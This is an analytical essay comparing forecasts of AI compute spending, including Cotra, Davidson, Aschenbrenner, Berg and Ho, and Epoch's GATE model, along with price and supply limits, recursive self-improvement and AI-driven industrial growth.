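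In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated some of the quantities used in Cotra's model. Their median answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in the model, and that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. When Hadshar put these answers into the model, its median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time for spending made the largest difference.

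The superforecasters greatly underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a run had already cost more than that by 2023. Even the faster growth Cotra forecast now looks slow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

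Most of that does not pay for a single training run, since Anthropic also needs compute for experiments and for serving its customers. But if its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the total would pass 1% of US GDP in early 2028. A single run that took a tenth of the total would pass 1% in late 2029. The cap could therefore start to matter within a few years, whereas on Cotra's schedule the largest run would still cost less than $200 billion in 2040 and would reach the cap some years later.

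### Davidson's limit on the growth of chip spending

Davidson extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up research and economic growth before it can do everything. He mainly asked how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that takeoff would require 10,000 times as much effective compute (four orders of magnitude), though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible.

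The model calculates spending on the largest run as the world's spending on compute times the fraction of that compute the run uses. Davidson guessed that after investors recognized AI's potential, the fraction would triple each year until it reached a limit. He guessed that world spending would double about every three years, based on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the wartime expansion of munitions production.

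He capped spending on one run at about 1% of world GDP, almost four times Cotra's limit in dollars. In most of his simulations, AI could do every cognitive task before any run became that expensive. The three-year doubling time therefore limits the forecast more than the cap does.

In a simplified version of the model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until the largest run can no longer take a bigger fraction of the world's chips, and by 0.4 a year after that. If the rising fraction provides one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take about 7.5 years. Growth in world spending provides 0.10 of the 0.4. If a binding cap held growth in world spending to the growth rate of output, those three would take 9.6 years, about two years longer.

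Davidson's full model adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. It also adds AI's own contribution to research and output, which shortens takeoff to about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with 10% of simulations below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, he settled on a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

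The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians of 2045 for that date and 3.6 years for takeoff.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. He had it doubling every three years, which would be a 1.6-fold rise in two years. Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft show a 2.9-fold rise between 2024 and 2026, or a doubling about every 15 months. American factories expanded combat aircraft production at about the same rate between 1942 and 1944.

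Davidson's three-year doubling time may still be a reasonable estimate of how fast the chip industry itself can grow. Doubling every three years means growing by 26% a year, and ASML's plans for lithography machines imply that capacity to make advanced chips will grow by about 25–30% a year. AI investment has grown faster because chipmakers have moved capacity from phones and computers to AI chips, and because some of the money has gone on higher prices. Once little capacity is left to move, Davidson's rate could become accurate for the quantity of chips, even though it was much too low for the first years of the boom.

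Davidson's fastest scenarios also depend on room to reallocate existing chips. In his simulations, takeoff can last less than a year if it needs little extra compute and the largest training run starts with a small fraction of the world's chips. A developer can then get most of the extra compute by using more of the chips that already exist, without waiting for new factories. In 2023, Davidson thought this fraction could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it would have room to rise by only one or two.

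### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that neither money nor supply would stop AI investment from doubling every year until 2030. The table gives his rough projection. The shares of GWP for 2028 and 2030 assume world output grows 3.2% a year from its 2026 level.

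| Year | AI investment | Share of GWP | Power needed, as a share of US electricity production | Wafers needed, as a share of TSMC's most advanced output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 0.1% | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 0.4% | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 1.5% | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 5.5% | 100% | 400% |

By 2030 the largest cluster of chips would cost over $1 trillion and use 100 gigawatts. It would have the computing power of about 100 million H100s, 10,000 times as much as the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.

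Aschenbrenner set no cap on AI investment and argued that revenue would justify each step. For example, if a third of the 350 million people who pay for Microsoft Office bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year. He also cited earlier booms such as British railways, where private investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's GDP, or roughly 4% of GDP a year, and noted that governments have borrowed far more in wartime.

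So far, investment has exceeded this projection. It will total about $0.8–1 trillion in 2026, compared with the projected $500 billion. But the projection is much harder to meet in its later years. At 5.5% of GWP, AI investment in 2030 would be well above the 1.5–3% that private investors could plausibly provide by then, though within the 4–9% that governments might command.

Aschenbrenner thought power would probably be the tightest constraint and chips would matter less, although he expected memory and advanced packaging to limit production in the near term. Memory has since become very scarce, and TSMC's customers now compete for advanced wafers. He estimated that building enough new chip factories and related plants could cost over $1 trillion. The investment he describes could cover this, but the plants would also have to be ready in time.

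Situational Awareness mentions that scarcity might make chips more expensive, but its projection assumes that compute per dollar improves by about 35% a year regardless. Investment rises 16-fold from 2026 to 2030, so yearly purchases of compute would rise 53-fold at that rate of improvement. If chip supply grew only in proportion to price (a supply elasticity of 1), yearly purchases of compute would rise 13-fold. The difference is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or more than a year of progress at the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that Situational Awareness assumes for the largest clusters.

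Cotra's limit applies to the compute for one training run, while Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars is the cost of building a whole cluster, which its owner can use for several years. The cluster would cost about 3% of the US GDP likely in 2030, or three times Cotra's limit, but one run would use only part of its value. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million to build, and cited common estimates of about $100 million for the training run alone. By the same ratio, a run on the trillion-dollar cluster would cost $200 billion, or about 0.6% of US GDP. The two forecasts disagree much more about when spending will reach this level than about whether one run could ever cost that much.

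Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a similar scale by extending current trends. The largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the forecast. AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, and at that rate it would also reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. According to Epoch AI, things that could break the trend include shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence, and tight regulation.

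### A national project

A government could also concentrate more of the existing compute in one place. Berg and Ho estimated that an American project funded at the Apollo program's share of GDP could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. The run would use 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and would come about two years ahead of the trend.

The first method started from the budget. The project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and compute per dollar improving by 30% a year. If it ran all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a number format that doubles that speed, it would complete 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second method added up the chips that American companies seemed likely to buy anyway. Together, these would equal 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same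 100 days. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, slightly more than the largest nuclear plant in the world can supply.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of so much demand on prices, but this matters fairly little because the two methods already differ by a factor of 2.5. If the government spent an extra $244 billion a year in a $900 billion world market, total spending would rise by 27%. At an elasticity of 1, prices would rise by 13%, and the project would get about 11% less compute than planned. Other buyers would also get 11% less for their money, so part of the project's compute would come at their expense.

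Pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway adds nothing to total demand, so it need not raise prices. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. At an elasticity of 1, the whole industry would have to spend 16 to 25 times as much to increase its yearly purchases by the same factor. Control over existing chips can therefore affect the size of one training run more than spending a higher share of output on AI. However, pooling can happen only once and leaves less compute for everything else.

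Some delays would remain even with unlimited money. Developers usually run a series of smaller experiments to find problems before a very large training run, and they cannot run all of these experiments at once. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### Why GATE puts a fifth of world output into AI

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, accounts for rising costs more explicitly than any of these forecasts, but its optimal level of spending is by far the highest. With its default settings, 20% of world output goes to AI immediately, or nearly $20 trillion a year. GATE's developers call this unrealistic. A later article, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), puts the optimal investment for 2025 in its simulations even higher, at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

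GATE's steep adjustment costs make such a rapid expansion very expensive. If yearly additions start at 100% of the stock, then under the default settings, raising spending 125-fold, from GATE's starting level of $200 billion to $25 trillion, buys only 4.5 times as much new compute in that year.

GATE still predicts this spending because its cost function makes investment more expensive but doesn't cap it. The model assumes that a single planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests to make households as well off as possible over time. Potlogea and Ho note that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that full automation would let AI capture much of this value. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward six months would be worth $25 trillion, ignoring the lower value of benefits that arrive later.

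The planner takes the sacrifice into account. By default, benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of delay, and an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to a household that has become twice as rich. In the simulations, the expected gains from automation are large enough to justify the sacrifice even after both discounts. The planner also knows in advance that enough compute will automate every task and doesn't have to persuade lenders or voters.

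GATE also does not limit how much spending can change from one year to the next. Its adjustment cost depends on the size of additions relative to the existing stock, so the planner can multiply spending at once if it accepts that cost. Real builders could not suddenly turn 20% of world output into data centres, because there are far too few chip factories, transformers and electricians. The *GATE* paper names energy and chip manufacturing as constraints that its cost function may not fully capture.

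Potlogea and Ho tried to use more conservative assumptions in the model. They first assumed that investors gain only part of the value of their research, which barely changed initial spending. They then added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. This lowered spending to about 15% of gross world product, still about 20 times the actual share in 2026.

The modelers take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they cannot fully explain the gap between the model and reality. The result is better evidence of how much investment might pay off than of how much is possible. An investor who expected full automation could reasonably want to spend far more than suppliers could use.

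The steep costs also mean that a spending cap would reduce compute in GATE by much less than it reduces spending. If the planner could spend only $5 trillion in the first year, about 5% of GWP, instead of $25 trillion, the budget would be 80% smaller but would buy only 37% less new compute. That would still be 2.8 times as much new compute as the starting level. Most of the last $20 trillion would go on higher costs. Forecasters who convert GATE's 20% share into compute at ordinary prices would therefore greatly overestimate how much AI could grow.

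### Where the forecasts account for higher prices

The forecasts handle scarcity in very different ways, and only GATE calculates a higher price when the industry expands faster.

| Forecast | Limit on spending | Treatment of higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1% of the largest economy's GDP for one run | No separate effect; only the cap limits how much compute money can buy |
| Davidson | World spending doubles every three years; about 1% of GWP for one run | Partly hidden in the growth limit and the cap |
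| Situational Awareness | No fixed cap; $8 trillion a year by 2030 | Mentioned, but missing from the projection |
| Berg and Ho | 0.8% of US GDP a year | Left out |
| *GATE* | No cap | Explicit, through adjustment costs |

A low cap on AI's share of output can produce a sensible forecast of compute for the wrong reason. A forecaster who assumes that AI can take only 2% of output and that prices stay constant may predict the same amount of compute as one who allows 4% and expects prices to double. They would still disagree about how much the rest of the economy has to give up and what would happen if new factories made chips cheaper. Only the second forecaster could estimate how much more compute a government would get by doubling the budget again.

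Correcting a forecast for price effects can also count the same scarcity twice. Davidson's growth rate already allows for the time it takes to build chip factories, so halving the growth it implies would probably be too pessimistic. A correction makes more sense for Cotra's cap, which reflects how much people would be willing to pay and has little to do with supply. Even there, the correction should depend on the growth of the whole industry, because one developer can multiply its own spending many times without much effect on prices if the rest of the industry stays the same size.

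### What happens if compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

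Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

Growth in A = (λ ÷ β) × growth in E

- Y is the time horizon.
- A is software efficiency.
- C is the compute used for training.
- E is the compute used for research experiments.
- λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research.
- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second gives the long-run rate of software progress. As ideas get harder to find, researchers need more and more experiments to maintain the same rate of improvement. Those experiments require compute, so software improves more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

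If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, the two equations combine into:

Growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute have grown at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

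Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same software but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. If γ falls as compute rises, progress would slow even if compute kept growing at the same rate.

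Under OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute up to 2030, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For these plans, the formula gives an arrival date of 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend, for an AI that can complete a month-long task half the time. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

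The forecast doesn't model the effect of demand on prices. It converts OpenAI's planned spending into compute on the assumption that compute per dollar will improve as quickly as it did from 2018 to 2025. If memory and advanced chips stay expensive, the same spending would buy less compute, and the slowdown could begin before 2028.

Physical supply alone could cause a slowdown of similar size. AI companies' compute has roughly tripled each year, but growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year once AI had taken the available capacity from other devices. This would halve the growth rate, so by the formula, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every 14 or 15. A single company could avoid some of the slowdown by getting a larger share of the world's chips, but the whole industry could not.

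The totals for 2026 show a mild slowdown at most. Epoch AI found in November that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling annually. The capacity to run AI agents had grown faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips have also improved in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure. Forecasts based only on operations may therefore exaggerate how much a chip shortage would slow the use of AI.

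Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs could slow before growth in total compute does, because those runs need very large data centres. In a discussion of AI in 2040, a speaker for Epoch AI expected training compute to stop growing fivefold a year within about two years because data centres take so long to build. Developers could keep up the pace by using all of a site such as OpenAI's Stargate for one very long run, but the speaker did not expect them to.

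The most disputable assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that compute, rather than researchers, limits software progress. In an appendix, they let software progress depend on both. If the two matter equally and have been growing at the same rate, halving the growth of compute alone would slow software progress by a quarter instead of a half. AI systems that could do the research themselves might also expand the research workforce very quickly, a possibility the main model excludes.

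This assumption also changes how far ahead a higher spending cap would put AI. In the example that began with AI at 1% of GWP, reaching the cap slowed the growth of effective compute by only about a quarter, because software kept improving at the same pace. If software progress slows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, growth falls by 59%. A cap of 20% instead of 5% would then put AI almost four years ahead, or about two years ahead at a supply elasticity of 1. If software needed no extra compute, the higher cap would put AI 11 months ahead.

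## Could AI progress accelerate without a larger share of output?

AI could loosen the limits on its own growth. AI systems might write more efficient software for existing chips, raise world output so that the same share buys more, or build the factories and power plants that are now scarce. Software gains could come soonest because they need no new factories, but in 2026 AI was probably still contributing too little to them to sustain an acceleration. The other two effects would take years longer.

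### Software that improves itself

Researchers have made AI software far more efficient without help from AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. If AI systems took over this research, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find the next gain sooner.

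This could continue only if the extra researchers outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a standard model of research:

Growth in A = constant × L^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency and L is research effort. As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Once AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, research effort (L) rises in proportion to efficiency (A), so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, r, so the condition is r > 1. If λ is 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would make progress 1.5 times as fast if r is 1.2 and three times as fast if r is 1.9. If r is 0.8, progress would slow by 44%.

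In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about 1.5 years of full automation.

These estimates come from limited data. They also cover a period when researchers had more compute every year, so some of the progress the model attributes to research effort may have come from the extra compute. And r could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

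The condition for sustained acceleration is stricter while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched. Below the threshold, AI can still speed up research, but each round of improvement adds less to the pace than the one before. They find that the effect has been growing, so it could cross the threshold soon.

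### Do experiments need more chips?

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. But those AI systems would have to share the chips with their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding researchers can keep speeding up research without more chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the number of chips limits how much research can speed up, however many researchers are added. The table shows the effect of multiplying research labour by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

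| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output | Highest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 30-fold | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading models, a lab needs ten times the compute to run the same number of experiments once those models are ten times larger.

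The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. But some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Records from four companies aren't enough to settle the question, especially since none of the companies ever had a hundred times more researchers with the same number of chips.

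AI would have to help more to make up for a cap on spending if slower growth in compute also slowed software research. In the earlier example, software efficiency tripled each year, and reaching the cap slowed the growth of effective compute by about a quarter. Software progress would have to become about 50% faster to restore the original pace. But if software research slowed in proportion to the growth in compute, AI would have to make software progress about 3.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

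Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI can do 90% of them almost instantly. If all the human researchers moved to the remaining 10%, research could become ten times as fast, but no faster until AI could do more of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes between AI doing more research per unit of compute and AI shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

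Other steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving it after that. Progress in fields such as biology may also depend on slow physical experiments.

### What AI developers reported in 2026

Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. AI completed a much smaller share of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, though that share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research and development would go about 35% faster. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the gain could be larger.

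In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to a Russian article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of code changes. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

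Google DeepMind measured progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after the start of April 2026, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

Google's leaders have sounded more confident. In the same week, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that the company was entering a path of recursive self-improvement. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and said there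 had been no sudden change (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

AI can make a real contribution to a new model without speeding up overall progress much. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up a key component of Gemini by 23%. If that component took 5% of the training time, the whole run would finish only about 1% sooner. The October report is better evidence than the executives' remarks because it measured the overall pace. But it covers only about six months of possible acceleration, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after further releases.

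Experts disagree about where this is heading. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one group that expects full automation of AI research, possibly followed by rapid acceleration. Another group sees AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. The 2026 figures fit either view, since both groups would expect AI to write most of the code before it sped up research much.

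### More output from the same share

If AI investment stayed at 3% of world output and output doubled, AI investment would double too. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could make the world economy grow roughly 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now. They argue mainly that an economy can build AI workers much faster than its human population can grow. More workers produce more output, which pays for more AI workers and more research.

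If AI's share of output stayed fixed, economic growth of 30% a year would add 0.11 orders of magnitude a year to AI spending, compared with 0.01 at today's growth rate. This large economic change would have a small effect on AI progress, since software efficiency already adds about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. In the most extreme scenario in Wachter and Wachter's model, AI raises US output by 58% by 2030. At a fixed share, AI spending would also rise by 58%, which is less than it grew in 2026 alone.

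AI investment also takes time to raise output in the rest of the economy. A $100 billion data centre counts towards GDP during construction, but its AI can't raise output elsewhere until it opens, typically after one to two years, and companies then need time to reorganise their work around AI. Suppose the data centre eventually adds $40 billion a year to world output, enough to give investors a 15% return while the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If AI investment stays at 3% of world output, only $1.2 billion of the first year's gain would go back into AI, and $4.8 billion over the equipment's lifetime, less than 5% of the original cost.

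The first data centre would have to add about 21 times as much to the economy as its owners needed to earn before the extra output could pay for a second without raising AI's share of output. AI companies can reinvest their own revenue much sooner, but that raises the share.

Tasks that AI can't do would slow output growth. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can do tasks that make up 20% of costs. If AI cuts the cost of these tasks by a factor of ten and workers move to the others, output rises by 22%. Another tenfold cut adds only about 2%, and even free AI could never raise output by more than 25% in total. Jones and Tonetti call the slowly improving tasks weak links. They calculate that past productivity growth would have been dramatically lower if no further tasks had been automated, even if the machines already in use had kept improving rapidly.

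Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that automating more tasks can still produce a burst of growth. If, within five years, AI took over tasks that made up half of all costs and did them almost for free, output could double, growing by about 15% a year. Growth would then slow again unless AI learned to do the remaining tasks.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises a more basic objection. In models of explosive growth, output depends on machines and AI workers, and the economy can keep adding both. If doubling them less than doubles output, growth eventually slows. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that research by AI workers can make up the difference. In their calculations, growth can accelerate even if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers directly raises output by only 0.68%, because the resulting research contributes another 0.32%.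 The article questions whether research would keep contributing that much if each new idea takes more work to find.

It also argues that production can't run far ahead of what people want to consume. This limit is weaker than it seems, at least at first, because new factories and power plants count as output before anyone buys what they make. Competing companies or governments might keep building for years, but private investors would stop if they saw no prospect of customers.

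### Factories that build factories

AI could also expand the supply of chips and power directly. A shortage of electricians would matter less if robots could do the wiring, and robots could ease their own shortage by building more robots. Supply elasticity would then rise. If it rose from 1 to 3, spending ten times as much on AI equipment would buy 5.6 times as much equipment instead of 3.2 times.

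Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that an economy run by AI and robots could double in size roughly every year if it reinvested everything it made. He calculates this from government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do at a competitive cost, including physical work through robots, but that production methods stay as they were in the United States in 2017. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

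The American economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output, and most of its investment only replaces what has worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them, but a lack of workers will no longer be a reason not to build once machines can do the work.

This speed is possible only after the economy has shifted to making mostly machinery, metals, buildings and energy. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, from the series of articles behind Binder's summary, models the path from today's economy. In the model, a planner decides how much to invest in each of 71 sectors while keeping people's consumption at its current level. Electricity is the slowest to expand of the sectors that growth most depends on, so the table uses it to track the economy's size.

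| | Factories keep their current hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of electricity output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Each doubling in the long run | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

These times assume that new equipment starts working immediately. If it takes half a year and the economy invests 50% of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with factories running around the clock. If it takes a year and the economy invests 30%, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help further, because the industries that make machines can't grow any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, since most of them are either in use or of little help to factories.

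A simpler version of the model shows how little the initial share of output matters. Suppose investors put a fraction s of GDP each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests all its own output and grows at a rate g. If k is the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after:

Years = ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) ÷ g

With g at 0.6 a year and k at 3, output doubles in about 4.9 years if s is 10%, 6.9 years if s is 3%, and 12.5 years if s is only 0.1%. Once the sector can copy itself, most of its growth comes from its own output, so a cap on outside investment delays the boom by a few years at most.

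But neither version makes AI investment easier in the first few years. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Robot factories would need many of the same machines, builders and electrical parts as data centres. The supply available to AI companies could therefore become less elastic before it became more elastic.

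Full automation of physical work is also a demanding assumption. Binder says current AI is not close to the level it would require. If AI reached that level in 2029 and the first doubling took four to five years, electricity output would not double until 2033 or 2034. A few tasks that only people could do would limit production less than they limit research on a tight schedule. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to those tasks.

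Natural resources would probably slow this growth without stopping it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have a small effect. Oil would run short after the economy had grown several-fold, and replacing all fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years at today's costs. Better production methods would speed growth up. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* considers factories without the space and services that human workers need, cheaper but less durable equipment, and methods that use more of the newly cheap labour.

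### Would chip production hold it back?

An automated economy would need chips to control robots and to run the AI systems that replace office workers. Binder finds that robots and chips would make up only a small part of that economy's output. Even if they cost ten times as much, the growth rate would barely change.

But a cheap input can still be a bottleneck. The capacity to make advanced chips is set to grow by only about 25–30% a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. If each chip could control only as many robots as before, chip production would have to double every year to keep up with the rest of Binder's economy.

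Several things would make it easier for AI progress to accelerate without a larger share of output. Companies could switch existing AI chips from less valuable uses to running factories. Software would also keep improving, and if its efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could run three times as many AI workers each year, more than a yearly doubling would need. AI engineers and robots might also help the chip industry expand, although it would still need new cleanrooms and machines first.

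The size of the problem depends on how much compute an AI worker needs, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* calls the cost of running suitable systems highly uncertain. Electricity would probably be scarcer than chips if each worker needs a modest amount of compute, as in the 71-sector model, but chips could hold back the first few doublings if the amount is very large. Either way, chip production looks more likely to delay industrial growth than to stop it permanently, because there would be a strong incentive to expand the scarcest industry first.

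### Cheaper AI may take a larger share

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that more efficient AI would increase the need for spending, even though the same work would take fewer chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had by then trained a strong model with unusually little compute.

The outcome depends on how readily AI replaces other inputs, above all human labour. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is above 1, a fall in the price of AI leads buyers to use so much more of it that they spend a larger share of their money on it. Below 1, the share falls. In a standard model:

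AI's share ÷ everything else's share = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose AI starts at 0.8% of world output and its price falls by a factor of ten.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% |

The cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. As a share of US GDP, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, because a second phone is of little use to someone who can use only one at a time.

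AI may take longer to reach that point. More efficient software makes large training runs more worthwhile, because the same chips can produce a better model. It also makes AI cheap enough for work that people used to do. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips rose more than a thousandfold while software became far more efficient. Efficiency therefore has not prevented spending from rising, but it may not have caused the rise, since models also became much more useful over the same period. The higher rents for old H100 chips in 2026 are better evidence for Epoch AI's view, because better models had made those chips' work more valuable.

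If AI could replace workers in every job, companies might eventually spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, which is about 60% of US GDP. Long before that, demand could exceed what the economy can supply. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, a tenfold fall in price would raise AI's share of world output to 7.5%, well above the 3% or so that private investors could plausibly provide by 2030. Chips and power would then become more expensive, offsetting part of the fall in AI's price.
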